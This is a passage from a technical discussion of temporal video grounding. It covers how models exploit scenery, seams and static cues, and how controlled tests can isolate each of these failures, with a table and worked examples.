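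Wei and colleagues have a similar case, in which AMR correctly rejects a man in black because he isn't standing in front of a tree at night. Another of their examples does depend on the action, because the model has to tell throwing from rubbing. A few selected examples can't show how often each kind of improvement occurs, but they make clear that a mixing method can raise the score by teaching a model to match objects and places more precisely.

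The most promising fix is to add footage with the same people, place and objects but without the action. AMR's distractors and the look-alike clips in CVA's boundary loss both approximate this. Swapping the scene inside the target would address the problem more directly, but it can make the query false. Li and colleagues' tests with frozen foregrounds also showed that models can use clothes and equipment as cues instead.

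These repairs conflict with each other. Replacing everything around the target breaks the link to the original surroundings, but it removes the most context and makes the change of source most obvious. Using similar replacements makes both the seam and the scenery less useful as cues, but these replacements are more likely to be false negatives. Keeping the original neighbours preserves useful context, but also the sequence of events, which a model can use to guess when the workout happens.

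### What a test has to vary

Replacing the surroundings at test time changes the source, seams, context and scenery together, so any of them could cause a lower score. Testing for one failure requires changing one of these factors and keeping the others fixed.

| Failure | Keep the same | Change | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seams | The target, the query and what the surroundings show | Where the joins fall and how abrupt they are | The predicted boundaries follow the joins |
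| Lost context | The target clips | Whether the earlier event is in the video | The model treats "again" the same way in both versions |
| Static cues in the target | The people, objects and place | When the action happens, or whether it does | The model chooses footage without the action |

*ContextShift* (2026), an object detection study, offers a good way to test the effect of seams. It measures how well detectors recognise objects on more and less suitable backgrounds, using 1,079 images with 30 backgrounds each, and repeats the test with five kinds of blending, from plain pasting to heavy colour adjustment. The size of the drop in recognition varied with the blending, but the overall pattern stayed the same, so pasting alone is unlikely to have caused it. A grounding test could similarly compare hard joins, gradual transitions and different join positions. With stored features, a tester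 could average the vectors on either side of a join, but editing the video and encoding it again would be more realistic.

A test for lost context needs pairs of videos. One version of the video of the running child would include both runs. In the other, the child would also rest from 10 to 20 seconds instead of running. "Child is running again" has a correct answer only in the first version, so the model must be able to answer that nothing matches. The plain query "Child is running" serves as a control, because the model should still find the later run in both versions, though the earlier run is also correct in the first.

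Static cues are the easiest to test without footage from another video. Suppose the tester repeats clips of the woman standing around after her workout, so that the gym stays in view until 150 seconds instead of 100, while keeping the video the same length. The scenery scorer now returns 50 to 150 seconds, and its IoU falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A model that recognises exercise should still return 60 to 90 seconds. Repeated clips could look unnatural, so longer original footage of the same room would be better where it exists.
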